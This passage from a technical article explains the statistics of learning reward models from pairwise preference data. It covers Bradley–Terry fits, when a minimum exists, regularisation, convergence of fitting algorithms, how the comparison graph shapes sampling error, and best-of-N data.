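Score thresholds also transfer badly between datasets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of a HelpSteer sample. It kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. Some of this difference may be real, since the two datasets' responses come from different sources.

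Reward scales may differ between prompts by more than an additive constant. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and compared each score with its rank among the responses to the same prompt. The relation between score and rank varied between prompts, so the same score could mean a fairly good response to one prompt and a mediocre one to another.

Subtracting each prompt's average score to make scores comparable across prompts also removes useful information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated each average from twelve separately generated responses, then kept the highest-scoring 30% of a pool of HelpSteer responses rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. Before the subtraction, the sets selected using the six models' scores had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection. After it, the averages were 0.07 to 0.33 lower, although the order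 within every prompt was unchanged.

All six models also did worse with the subtraction on IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow instructions. So the offsets in these models do more good than harm for selecting highly rated responses. That may not be the right aim for a training set, because it favours prompts that already get good answers. In a preliminary test, the researchers found no difference between models fine-tuned on data selected with and without the subtraction.

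### Comparisons and ratings across prompts

Judges could supply the missing links by comparing responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley–Terry model allows such comparisons and that they can improve the labels. Two responses usually differ more in reward when they answer different prompts, so the better one is easier to pick. In Sun and colleagues' example with normally distributed rewards, judges correctly label about 67.5% of pairs from the same prompt. If average rewards vary as much across prompts as rewards vary within a prompt, using different prompts doubles the variance of the difference in reward, and judges correctly label about 72.5% of pairs.

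This calculation assumes that judges compare responses to different prompts as reliably as responses to the same prompt. That seems plausible for two versions of the same question but doubtful for a question about astrophysics and one about relationships. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) says that comparisons across prompts make sense if people judge all responses by one underlying reward function, but that this function may change so sharply between prompts that learning about one helps little with another.

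Ratings are an alternative, because they depend on the level of a reward as well as on differences. One exact rating per prompt, on the same scale as the reward, would fix every prompt's constant. With a squared-error loss on ratings, the average loss over a prompt's responses splits into two parts:

- the error in how the responses differ from their own average
- the square of the average score minus the average rating.

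Adding an offset to a prompt affects only the second part. To test how much this part helps, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters in three ways: with the correct average ratings, with the averages shuffled among prompts, and without the second part. The last version leaves the offsets undetermined, as comparisons do.

They then used each model to select the top 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts. For the larger size, training on the correct averages led to selections rated 0.118 points higher than training without averages and 0.111 points higher than training on shuffled averages. But the model trained without averages was slightly better at ordering responses to the same prompt, with 76.1% of pairs correct compared with 75.3%. The smaller size showed the same pattern. The rating gains are modest on a scale from 0 to 4, but they appeared in every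 repetition.

Signs of satisfaction in real conversations can replace formal ratings. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model to predict these signs on one scale for all prompts. It measures how often the model scores a response with a positive signal above one with a negative signal, even when the prompts differ, and reports better results than for conventional reward models. In the HelpSteer selection test, however, the set chosen by the WildReward model had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of averages for the six other models.

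## Binary choices, the existence of a minimum, and unfinished training

The proof assumed soft labels, but most datasets record only which trajectory the judge chose. With unlimited data this makes no difference. The cross-entropy loss for one record is linear in the label, so its average over many judgements of the same pair equals the loss at the average label. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the average label approaches the soft label σ(G(A) − G(B)). The expected loss on binary labels therefore equals the soft-label loss for every reward model, so the two losses have the same minimisers.

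Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, prove a version of this result for free scores, where each item has its own adjustable number. They show that, for a fixed set of items, the fitted scores converge to the true ones as the number of judges grows, provided a convention such as making the scores sum to zero sets the additive constant. Their theorem assumes that a unique best fit exists, but there may not be one when the number of labels is finite.

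Binary labels also make it harder to check whether training has finished. The average entropy of the labels is no longer a useful benchmark, because a single binary label has zero entropy whatever the true probability. For the two driving routes, no model can have an expected loss below 0.682, but a model trained on one judge's choice can get its training loss as close to zero as we like. If many judges compare the same pair, the entropy of their split is a lower bound on the training loss for that pair.

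### When a minimum exists

If five judges compare the two routes, they all agree with probability 0.574⁵ + 0.426⁵, or about 0.076. When they do, widening the learned gap in favour of their choice always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum.

When there are more than two trajectories, we can draw an arrow from winner to loser for every recorded choice. The data are strongly connected if a chain of arrows leads from every trajectory to every other. By a classical theorem, the loss with one free score per trajectory has a finite minimiser, unique up to a constant added to every score, if and only if the data are strongly connected. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* credits the condition to Zermelo and to Lester Ford, who published on it in 1957. Ford worked with positive strengths, and Wu and colleagues translate his theorem to the logarithmic scores used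 here.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that no chain of wins leads from A to Z. Let S be the group containing A and every trajectory that a chain from A reaches, and let T contain the rest. No trajectory in S has beaten one in T, since otherwise a chain from A would reach into T. Adding the same positive amount t to every score in T leaves the gaps within each group unchanged and makes every recorded win of T over S more probable. If there are any such wins, the loss keeps falling as t grows, so no finite setting is a minimiser. If there are none, the loss doesn't change, so a minimiser can't be unique up to one constant.

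The converse takes two steps. Suppose the data are strongly connected, with n trajectories and N records, and let R be the difference between the highest and lowest scores. A chain of at most n − 1 wins leads from the lowest-scoring trajectory to the highest. Scores rise by R along it, so in at least one of these wins the loser scores at least R/(n − 1) more than the winner. That record alone has a loss of

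log(1 + e^(R/(n − 1))) > R/(n − 1).

Setting all scores equal gives a total loss of N log 2. Any setting with R above (n − 1)N log 2 is therefore worse than equal scores, so we can ignore it. If we also fix one score at 0, the remaining settings form a closed and bounded set. The loss is continuous, so it has a minimum on this set.

Uniqueness follows because each term log(1 + e^(−x)) of the loss is strictly convex in the gap x, meaning that its value at the midpoint of two different gaps is below the average of its values at those gaps. If two minimisers gave different values for any compared gap, their midpoint would have a lower loss than either, which is impossible. They therefore give the same value for every compared gap, so by the argument along chains they differ by a single constant.

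The theorem also explains why soft labels need only ordinary chains of comparisons. A label strictly between 0 and 1, such as a tie recorded as 0.5, counts partly as a win for each side, so it produces arrows in both directions.

### How many binary labels this takes

The four trajectories in the earlier example had true returns of 2, 0.5, 1 and −1, and three exact labels recovered them. Suppose instead that ten judges compare each of the three pairs. Because the comparisons form a tree, the data are strongly connected only if each pair has at least one win in each direction. The probability of this is about 0.62 with ten judges per pair and about 0.98 with thirty. Large gaps in return are the main obstacle, since ten judges unanimously prefer a trajectory that is better by 3 61% of the time.

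*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) gives a general bound on the probability that the data fail to be strongly connected. If the comparison graph is connected, every compared pair has at least L judgements, and the best of n items has κ times the strength of the worst, this probability is at most n(n − 1)(κ/(1 + κ))^L. The bound goes to zero as L grows, but it is cautious because it requires each item in every compared pair to win at least once, and cycles in the graph can make the data strongly connected without that.

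*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* gives a bound based on the whole graph. The bound uses the Fisher information matrix, a version of the Laplacian that gives little weight to comparisons with nearly certain outcomes. If the matrix's smallest non-zero eigenvalue is at least 2 log n divided by the number of comparisons, strong connectivity fails with probability at most 2/√n. For 100 trajectories whose returns span a range of 3, with all pairs compared equally often, three judgements per pair are enough for the theorem to apply, and the probability of failure is then at most 0.2. The real probability is presumably much lower, since each trajectory takes part in 297 comparisons.

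Preference data for language models usually fall far short of this. If the data consist of separate pairs with one judgement each, the loss has no minimum over free scores, however many pairs there are.

### What the data still determine

Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, work out what can be learned when the condition fails. For any two trajectories there are three cases:

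| Chains of wins | Fitted probability that the first beats the second |
|---|---|
| In both directions | Strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Only from the first to the second | 1 |
| In neither direction | Arbitrary |

Suppose the only records are that A beat B and C beat B. The comparison graph is connected, so exact labels would have determined all the reward gaps. With these binary labels, A and C both end up infinitely far above B, but no chain of wins leads from A to C or back, so the best possible fit is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1 that A beats C.

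It therefore makes sense to look for chains of wins before fitting a model. Butler and Whelan use a standard algorithm to find which items are connected by such chains, then discard the records with a fitted probability of 1 and estimate finite scores within each strongly connected group. Score differences are meaningful within a group, but the groups themselves can at most be ordered.

A judge who always prefers the trajectory with the higher return never produces a loop of wins, so every group consists of one trajectory and all the gaps grow without limit. The data determine the full order only if they include every adjacent pair. If nobody compared the fifth- and sixth-best trajectories, swapping them would not contradict any recorded comparison, because no third trajectory lies between them.

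Consistent binary choices are therefore far less efficient than exact labels. Any tree of 8,999 exact labels is enough for 9,000 trajectories, but 8,999 binary comparisons from a consistent judge are enough only if they happen to be the adjacent pairs, which nobody knows in advance. Finding the order through binary comparisons takes at least log₂(9,000!) of them in the worst case, or about 105,000. Choosing pairs at random takes far more, since even a random half of all 40.5 million pairs would leave about 4,500 adjacent pairs in an unknown order.

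### Ten wins against one

A training algorithm still returns some order for A and C when the data don't determine one. Suppose A beat B ten times, C beat B once, and gradient descent adjusts three free scores that start at zero. The total loss is

10 log(1 + e^(−(A − B))) + log(1 + e^(−(C − B))),

where the letters now stand for learned scores. Once the gaps are large, the force pushing A up is about 10e^(−(A − B)), and the force pushing C up is about e^(−(C − B)). If the force on A is larger, A pulls further ahead of C, which weakens that force relative to the other. The two forces therefore approach equality, where

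10e^(−(A − B)) = e^(−(C − B)), so A − C = ln 10 ≈ 2.3.

With this lead, A has a predicted probability of 0.91 of beating C, although both won all their comparisons. The lead comes from the number of comparisons, which whoever collected the data may have chosen for reasons unrelated to quality. Ten straight wins are better evidence of a large gap than one win. But if A is truly 3 better than B and C is 5 better than B, the same eleven results occur with probability 0.61, and the learned order of A and C is wrong.

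### Weight decay, smoothing and early stopping

Several standard forms of regularisation, which changes the training problem to favour moderate solutions, keep the gaps finite. The table shows the results of three of them on the same eleven records. Weight decay here means adding 0.05 times the sum of the squared scores to the total loss, and label smoothing means replacing each label of 1 with 0.9.

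| Method | A − B | C − B | A − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, continued indefinitely | No limit | No limit | 2.30 |
| Weight decay | 4.03 | 2.84 | 1.19 |
| One extra win each way for each compared pair | 2.40 | 0.69 | 1.70 |
| Label smoothing | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 |

All four methods rank B last, which follows from the data. Their results otherwise differ, so the size of each finite gap depends largely on the method.

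The extra wins are a special case of a method Yan (2014) proposed in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*. Yan adds a small number ε of wins in each direction to every pair that has been compared. He shows that a unique finite fit then exists exactly when the undirected comparison graph is connected. In an example with four items, the order stays the same for every ε from 0.001 to 2, while the gap between the best and worst items shrinks from 7.6 to 0.7.

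An older method adds ε to every pair, including those that were never compared. On the same four items, it ranks item 2 above item 4 when ε = 0.1 but below item 4 when ε = 0.5. A chain of wins leads from item 2 to item 4 and none leads back, so the data determine their order, and the larger ε reverses it.

A penalty can also hide missing comparisons. In *ChoiceRank*, Maystre and Grossglauser (2017) estimate which links people click on a website from the traffic to each page. They place a Gamma prior, an assumption about likely values before seeing the data, on each page's strength. They prove that with a suitable shape for this prior, there is always a unique best fit, whatever the structure of the network. This makes computation easier, but if the comparisons fall into separate components, the prior alone determines how strengths in different components compare, and you can't tell this from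 the fitted values.

Limiting the scores to a fixed range has a different side effect, as it can bias them towards the middle. Wang, Shah and Ravi (2019), in *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons*, simulated 25 items with true scores from −1 to 1 and five comparisons per pair. Limiting the fitted scores to that range made the estimates too low for the best items and too high for the worst, because random errors near the edge could only go inwards. Allowing scores from −2 to 2 greatly reduced this bias.

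They also point out that with no limit the mean squared error is infinite, because an item may win every comparison by chance. In their simulation, the best item does so with a probability of only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the infinite average is a poor guide to a typical fit. With one judgement per pair, however, it is normal for an item to win every comparison.

Label smoothing is the only method in the table that removes the advantage of frequent comparison, since it changes every record in the same way. However, its bias remains even with unlimited data, because smoothing in effect replaces the correct link function with a wrong one. If P is truly 1 above Q and Q is 1 above S, smoothing by 0.1 in both directions puts P 1.55 above S. A trajectory T that is truly 2.1 above S and compared directly with S is placed only 1.47 above it, so P ranks above T even though T is better.

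Christiano's allowance for random answers doesn't guarantee that the loss has a minimum. It changes the predicted probability to 0.05 + 0.9σ(gap) and leaves the label at 1. The loss therefore keeps falling as the gap grows, approaching 0.051 instead of 0.

Early stopping keeps gaps finite by ending training before they become large. With a single recorded win and gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, the learned gap reaches 5 after about 760 steps and 10 after about 110,000. The gap therefore depends on how long training runs, not on how much better the winner is. In the example of ten wins against one, early stopping shrinks A's lead over C, but A is ahead from the first step.

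### When the model shares parameters

A reward model rarely has a separate score for each trajectory, and sharing parameters across trajectories can give the loss a minimum that it would lack with separate scores. Suppose the reward is w times the length of a response, and the data are ten pairs in which no response appears twice and the longer response is always one unit longer. If the longer response wins seven times, the loss is lowest at w = ln(7/3), or about 0.85, because all ten results depend on the same w. If the longer response wins all ten, the loss keeps falling as w increases, so it has no minimum.

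For models that are linear in their parameters, Butler and Whelan use a general result about logistic regression. A finite fit either doesn't exist or isn't unique when the parameters can move in some direction without making any recorded choice less probable. A large network can often fit all its training labels, and scaling up its output then lowers the loss further. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes predicted probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models. It adds a Kullback–Leibler divergence penalty and proves that the new objective has a finite minimizer.

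Direct Preference Optimization has the same problem in another form, because an infinite gap in its implied reward means that the losing response has zero probability. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) studies a simplified case with a separate parameter for each response. In this case, a policy reaches the lowest possible loss if it gives every losing response zero probability and every winning response any positive probability. Almost all the probability can then go to responses that are not in the data. Real policies share parameters across responses, but the paper notes that they can have billions of parameters, while the data often contain only one label per pair.

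### What "trained to convergence" means

Even when a minimum exists, training has to reach it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues apply their result to a reward function "learned (to convergence)", but their algorithm runs a preset number of gradient steps on a neural network and does not check whether the loss is at its minimum.

With free scores the loss is convex, so any point where the gradient is zero is a global minimiser. This isn't true of network weights. For example, if a model's learned gap is the product uv of two weights, the true gap is 1 and the label is exact, then u = v = 1 and u = v = −1 are both global minimisers. The gradient is also zero at their midpoint, u = v = 0, but the loss there is 0.693 instead of 0.582, and training that starts there never moves. Random starting weights avoid this point, but a gradient near zero still doesn't show that a network has reached a global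 minimum.

Convergence can be slow even in the convex case. Zermelo's algorithm, the classical way to fit free scores, repeatedly replaces each item's strength by

number of wins ÷ Σ [ number of comparisons with j / (own strength + strength of j) ],

where the sum runs over the item's opponents j. If the data are strongly connected, it converges from any positive starting point. Mark Newman's more recent version rearranges the equation and is usually faster. Han and colleagues explain the difference by calculating each method's convergence factor, the number by which one pass over all the items eventually multiplies the remaining error. The table shows their results for 500 simulated items with 100 comparisons per compared pair and a wide spread of strengths. The number of passes needed to reduce the error a million-fold follows from the factor.

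| Pattern of comparisons | Zermelo: factor | Passes | Newman: factor | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0.849 | 85 | 0.149 | 8 |
| Two clusters with few links | 0.910 | 147 | 0.707 | 40 |
| Mostly between two groups | 0.836 | 78 | 0.128 | 7 |

These factors apply when the algorithm updates one item at a time and uses each new value immediately, which Newman's version requires. When Han and colleagues updated all items at once, Newman's version failed to converge on data in which 20 items formed a single loop of wins, while Zermelo's algorithm still converged, though slowly.

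Both methods are slowest when few comparisons link the two clusters. A common rule, stopping when the estimates change little between passes, is also least reliable there. If each pass multiplies the error by 0.910, the remaining error is about ten times the latest change, compared with less than a fifth of it for a factor of 0.149. If the data aren't strongly connected, no finite solution exists, which according to Butler and Whelan is the usual reason such algorithms reach their iteration limit. Han and colleagues kept only the largest strongly connected part of two of their real datasets.

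These results are about free scores and don't predict how long a neural network needs.

### From excess loss to errors in the gaps

In practice, training stops slightly above the minimum loss, and how much the remaining excess matters depends on the true reward gaps. If a reward model overestimates one gap by 1 and the label is exact, the excess loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label and the prediction, in nats.

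| True gap | Fitted gap | Excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.120 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.00002 |

For large gaps, the excess caused by a given error in the fitted gap falls by a factor of about 2.7 with each extra unit of true gap, because the probabilities are already close to 1 and hardly change. An excess of 0.001 on one comparison allows an error of about 0.1 when the true gap is 1, but when the true gap is 5, the fitted gap can be anywhere from 4.5 to 5.6. However, the same excess never allows an error of more than about 0.022 in a predicted probability.

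*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* extends this reasoning to a whole set of scores. It gives a lower bound on the expected excess loss. The bound grows with the square of the score errors when they are small, but only in proportion to them when they are large. For one pair with a true gap of 1 and a fitted gap of 2, the bound is 0.040, about half the actual excess of 0.083. The bound uses the same Fisher information matrix as before, so comparisons with nearly certain outcomes contribute little to it.

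Recovering the order of trajectories is easier than recovering the reward gaps between them. A model that reverses a directly compared pair incurs an excess loss on that pair of at least 0.111 if the true gap is 1, or 0.011 if it is 0.3. For small gaps, this minimum is roughly one eighth of the squared gap. So if the excess loss summed over all exact labels is below 0.011, the model correctly orders every directly compared pair with a true gap of at least 0.3.

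However, training software usually reports the average loss, and a small average excess can hide a large error. With 10,000 comparisons, an average excess of 0.001 nats adds up to 10 nats, which could all come from one pair. If that pair has a true gap of 1, its learned gap could be about −14.5. If it is also the only link between two parts of the dataset, every learned gap between those parts is wrong by about 15.5, even though all the other comparisons fit perfectly.

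## How sampling error depends on the pattern of comparisons

Even when training reaches the minimum, a finite number of binary labels only gives an estimate of each return gap. Suppose m judges compare a pair, and each chooses the better trajectory with probability p. The share who choose it has a variance of p(1 − p)/m. The learned gap is the log-odds of that share, and near p the log-odds change 1/(p(1 − p)) times as fast as the share. The variance of the learned gap is therefore about

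[1/(p(1 − p))]² × p(1 − p)/m = 1/(m p(1 − p)).

For two evenly matched trajectories and 100 labels, this is 0.04, which means a standard deviation of 0.2.

In a chain, the learned gap between the two ends is the sum of the gaps along the way. The errors in different links are independent, so their variances add. With 25 evenly matched links and 100 labels per link, the learned gap between the ends has a variance of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If each trajectory is really 0.04 better than the one before, the ends differ by 1, and the learned order of the ends is wrong about 16% of the time. The chain uses 2,500 labels, but if 100 judges compared the ends directly, the majority would be wrong less than once in 100,000 times.

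Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues could rely on a sparse chain of comparisons because their labels were exact. If each pair of neighboring trajectories had 100 binary labels instead, the estimated difference in reward between the two ends of a line of 9,000 trajectories would have a standard deviation of about 19.

### How far apart to compare

A label is less informative when its outcome is nearly certain. With 100 labels, the variance of a learned reward gap is 0.04 for a true gap of 0, 0.05 for a gap of 1, 0.22 for a gap of 3 and 1.5 for a gap of 5. Comparing two trajectories through an intermediate one can therefore give a more precise estimate than comparing them directly. Suppose the reward of A is 5 above that of C and 1,000 labels are available. Using them all to compare A with C gives a standard deviation of 0.39. If B lies halfway between them, using 500 labels to compare A with B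 and 500 to compare B with C reduces it to 0.24.

If a chain of equal links spans a fixed range of reward and the links share a fixed number of labels equally, the variance of the estimated difference between its ends is proportional to 1/(g² p(1 − p)). Here g is the true reward gap across each link, and p is the probability that the better trajectory wins. The variance is lowest at g ≈ 2.4, where p is about 92%. This calculation assumes many labels, because with few, judges may never choose the worse trajectory, and then the loss may have no minimum.

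### Comparisons as a network of resistors

Most comparison graphs have loops, so several chains link the same two trajectories. The Fisher information matrix combines the evidence from all of them. It is the Laplacian of the comparison graph, but with a weight of m p(1 − p) on each compared pair instead of 1. With many labels, the variance of the learned gap between A and B is approximately

(e_A − e_B)ᵀ I⁺ (e_A − e_B),

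where e_A is a vector with 1 for A and 0 elsewhere, and I⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the information matrix, which works like an inverse but leaves out the shared constant.

The same formula gives the effective resistance between two points in an electrical network. Each compared pair acts as a resistor with resistance 1/(m p(1 − p)). Resistances along a single route add, just as variances add along a chain. When two separate routes join the same points, the reciprocals of their resistances add, so the total resistance is lower than that of either route.

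Adding 100 labels that compare the two ends of the 25-link chain turns it into a loop and reduces the variance of the gap between those ends from 1 to about 0.04. The least certain gap is now between trajectories on opposite sides of the loop, which are joined by two routes of 13 links. Each route has a resistance of 0.52, so the variance of the gap is 0.26 and its standard deviation is 0.51. The largest standard deviation has therefore roughly halved with 4% more labels.

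If only one compared pair connects two parts of the comparison graph, the estimated reward difference between any trajectory in one part and any trajectory in the other includes the full variance of that pair's estimated difference.

### Algebraic connectivity

The second-smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix, λ₂, is called the algebraic connectivity, and no learned gap has a variance above 2/λ₂. This eigenvalue measures how much information the data contain about the pattern of errors that is hardest to detect. In a path, where each trajectory is compared only with its neighbours, that pattern is a gradual drift from one end to the other, in which every gap between neighbours is slightly wrong and the errors add up.

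The table compares three patterns for 26 trajectories with equal returns and 2,500 labels. In a star, judges compare every trajectory with one central trajectory. In a complete graph, they compare every pair.

| Pattern | Labels per compared pair | λ₂ | Limit 2/λ₂ | Largest gap variance | Average gap variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 100 | 0.36 | 5.49 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Star | 100 | 25 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.077 |
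| Complete | 7.7 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The star has as many compared pairs as the path, but its largest variance is 12.5 times smaller because no two trajectories are more than two links apart. Comparing all 325 pairs only halves the star's largest variance. The gap between the star and the path widens with more trajectories. With 100 labels per link and 9,000 trajectories, the star's largest variance is still 0.08, while the path's rises to 360.

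Sampling error also depends on which trajectory is at the centre of the star. If the central trajectory's reward is 3 higher than all the others, the outcomes are nearly certain, and the variance of the estimated gap between two outer trajectories rises from 0.08 to 0.44.

### Bounds for any graph

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved bounds for a family of models that includes Bradley–Terry and Thurstone. They assume a connected graph and a known limit on the size of the scores. In their Laplacian, each pair's weight is its share of all the labels.

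Their first theorem shows that, with n trajectories and M labels, the average squared error in the gaps between compared trajectories is of order n/M whatever the shape of the graph. The three patterns in the table are consistent with this, since the gap variance for directly compared pairs is 0.04 in each. A validation set drawn from the same pairs therefore can't reveal a bad pattern of comparisons. A path and a complete graph would look equally good on it, although the average error over all pairs is nine times larger for the path.

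The second theorem bounds the error in the scores themselves, shifted to sum to zero. The total squared error of the best fit is at most a constant times n/(λ₂M), and no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than n²/M on any graph. The star and the complete graph both achieve this order, so for a fixed range of scores, no other graph can improve on them by more than a constant factor.

However, the upper bound can be far too high. For the path in the table, the bound 2/λ₂ is about 15 times the average gap variance, and this ratio grows roughly in proportion to the path's length. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) notes that the bounds are not sharp in general and that they are for the worst case, in which any item may occupy any position in the graph.

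Shah's team also compared pairwise choices with numerical ratings. The error scales the same way with the numbers of items and labels for both, up to constant factors, so the better choice depends on how noisy a single judgement of each kind is.

*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* removes the strong assumption that the scores have a known limit. Its error bound uses the information matrix instead of the plain Laplacian, so it depends on the score gaps between compared items rather than the range of all the scores. The difference is clearest for a banded graph, in which judges compare only items whose ranks differ by at most W. If n items have scores spread evenly from −B to B, the older bound contains a factor of e^(4B) and the new one contains a factor of e^(4BW/n). For 100 items with B = 2 and W = 25, these factors are about 2,981 and 7.4.

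The paper reports simulations of this with 100 items and five comparisons per compared pair, averaged over 100 runs for each setting. The observed error followed the new bound more closely than the old one as the range of scores and the width of the band varied. A banded graph requires a rough ranking in advance, but the paper suggests that such a graph can arise when the choice of the next pair depends on current estimates.

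### From gap errors to wrong orders

A learned gap can be quite wrong and still give the correct order. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* shows in a short lemma that if the error in a learned gap is smaller than the true gap, the learned gap has the correct sign. For example, if A is truly 2 above B, any error below 2 leaves A ahead.

This gives a lower limit on accuracy, the share of test pairs that the reward model orders correctly. Choose a threshold k. The share of pairs with a gap error of k or more is at most the mean squared gap error divided by k². All other pairs are in the correct order if their true gap is at least k. Accuracy is therefore at least

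(share of pairs with a true gap of at least k) − (mean squared gap error)/k².

Suppose 80% of test pairs have a true gap of at least 1. If the mean squared gap error is 0.04, the table's value for the complete graph, accuracy is at least 76%. If it is 0.36, the value for the path, accuracy is only guaranteed to be at least 44%. This guarantee is no use, because guessing would get about half the pairs right, though actual accuracy could be much higher than 44%.

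### Connectivity when the model shares parameters

Algebraic connectivity applies to free scores, but a reward network shares its parameters across trajectories. The same paper defines a connectivity degree for any model class. Take two reward functions f and g from the class, and divide

- the mean squared difference between their gaps on compared pairs, by
- the variance of f − g among test responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts.

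The connectivity degree is the smallest value of this ratio over all choices of f and g. A low value means that two reward functions in the class can nearly agree on every compared pair but disagree widely on the test responses, so the training data hardly distinguish them.

With free scores, one prompt and equally weighted test responses, the connectivity degree is the number of responses times λ₂ of the Laplacian that Shah's team use. It is 0.015 for the path in the table, 1.04 for the star and 2.08 for the complete graph. For a reward that is linear in a set of features, the connectivity degree is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares how much the features vary between compared responses with how much they vary in the test data. If compared responses almost always have the same length but test responses don't, the comparisons contain little information about the reward for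 length, and the connectivity degree is low. A dataset of separate pairs is disconnected for free scores but can have a high connectivity degree for a linear model.

The paper's estimation bound assumes that the true reward belongs to the class, that training reaches the minimum, and that all scores lie between −B and B. With high probability, the mean squared gap error on test pairs is then at most a constant times

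(complexity of the class + a term that shrinks as 1/√M) / (c_B × connectivity degree).

The complexity term measures how well the class can fit random labels, and c_B = σ(2B)(1 − σ(2B)). The proof first bounds the excess loss from learning with M labels. It then converts this excess into a gap error on compared pairs, a step that depends on c_B because the loss is flattest where outcomes are nearly certain. Finally, it uses the connectivity degree to convert that gap error into an error on test pairs.

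This generality makes the bound weaker. The bound on squared error falls as 1/√M, compared with 1/M in the results of Shah's team, so halving it takes about four times as many labels instead of twice as many. The factor 1/c_B also rises from about 9.5 at B = 1 to about 22,000 at B = 5. Together with the threshold argument, the bound gives a lower limit on accuracy that improves with larger true gaps (called margins in the paper) and higher connectivity. This limit has unspecified constants, so it doesn't give a numerical accuracy.

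### Tests with 16 items

To test these predictions, the researchers generated 16 random items that served as both prompts and responses. The true reward was the similarity between a prompt and a response, measured from −1 to 1 by a randomly generated two-layer neural network. They trained networks with the same architecture on simulated comparisons, measured accuracy over all pairs, and repeated each test with five random seeds.

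In the first test, the researchers replaced the true rewards for each prompt with evenly spaced ones in the same order, so that no two responses had rewards less than 0.125 apart. This increased accuracy considerably when there were few comparisons, especially on the pairs whose original rewards were closest. The advantage shrank as the data grew.

The second test kept the reward fixed and varied the rejected responses from mostly very bad to mostly very good. Both extremes lowered the connectivity degree. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but it wasn't always good when connectivity was high. One reason is that the connectivity degree describes the two reward functions in the class that are hardest to tell apart, and the true reward may be neither of them.

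In the third test, the researchers chose the rejected responses to maximize connectivity. This improved accuracy when margins were large and connectivity was the limiting factor, but not when margins were very small.

The measurements of connectivity are approximate because they come from training two networks to search for the smallest ratio, and a search that misses the minimum gives a value that is too high. Choosing the rejected responses in this way also requires knowing the true reward, which in practice the comparisons are meant to reveal.

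### Best-of-N data

Margins and connectivity can conflict in best-of-N sampling, a common way of collecting preference data for language models. A model writes N responses to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the dataset pairs it with either a randomly chosen rejected response or the worst one. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) studied what happens as N grows, assuming the judge always picks the response with the highest true reward.

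Their clearest results are for a simplified version in which the rejected response is a fresh random sample. It can then be better than the chosen one, which keeps the learned gaps finite. Up to a constant for each prompt, the learned reward of a response is

log(probability that it is the best of N / probability that the language model writes it).

Here are the values for four responses that the language model writes equally often:

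| Response | Learned reward, N = 2 | Learned reward, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.56 | 1.28 |
| Second | 0.22 | −0.95 |
| Third | −0.29 | −4.16 |
| Worst | −1.39 | −9.70 |

The order is correct for both values of N, but the gaps aren't the true ones. They depend only on N and on how often the language model writes each response, so true rewards of 10, 9, 8 and 7 would give the same table as 10, 1, 0.9 and 0.8. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the order is always correct in this version if no two rewards are equal. They also prove that the gaps eventually grow in proportion to N.

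Meanwhile, as N grows, the comparisons concentrate on the best response, and the comparison graph approaches a star with that response at its centre. In the example, the share of comparisons that include the best response rises from 62.5% for N = 2 to 93% for N = 8, while the share between the two worst responses falls from 8.3% to 0.13%. If the rejected response is instead the worst of a second sample of N, the graph approaches a single link between the best and worst responses, and the share of comparisons that include the middle responses approaches zero.

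Pukdee and colleagues describe connectivity as exponentially small in N, but their upper bound for the first version also contains a term that doesn't shrink. With free scores and equally likely responses, connectivity approaches half its value for a complete graph, because a star is still fairly well connected. Nearly certain outcomes may be the larger problem in this case. For N = 8, the worst response beats the best about once in 59,000 comparisons, so comparing the two gives little information about the size of the gap between them. The connectivity degree doesn't account for this.

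### Choosing N

In a synthetic test of the simplified version, again with 16 items, larger N gave higher accuracy when comparisons were few. With 8,192 or more comparisons, N = 2 was at least as good as larger values, and with 131,072 it beat N = 8 by up to 10%.

Pukdee and colleagues also used prompts from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, with responses from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. An existing reward model served as the true reward, and the new model learned only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model. Larger N again helped when data were scarce. With more data, N = 2 did as well as larger N but never better. The researchers suggest that connectivity may matter less here because the test pairs were not spread evenly over all responses. A linear layer is also a much smaller model class than free scores, which could make weak connectivity less harmful.

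On this dataset, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with N = 2. The first option requires generating 32,768 responses and the second 16,384. The researchers therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating responses is the main expense.

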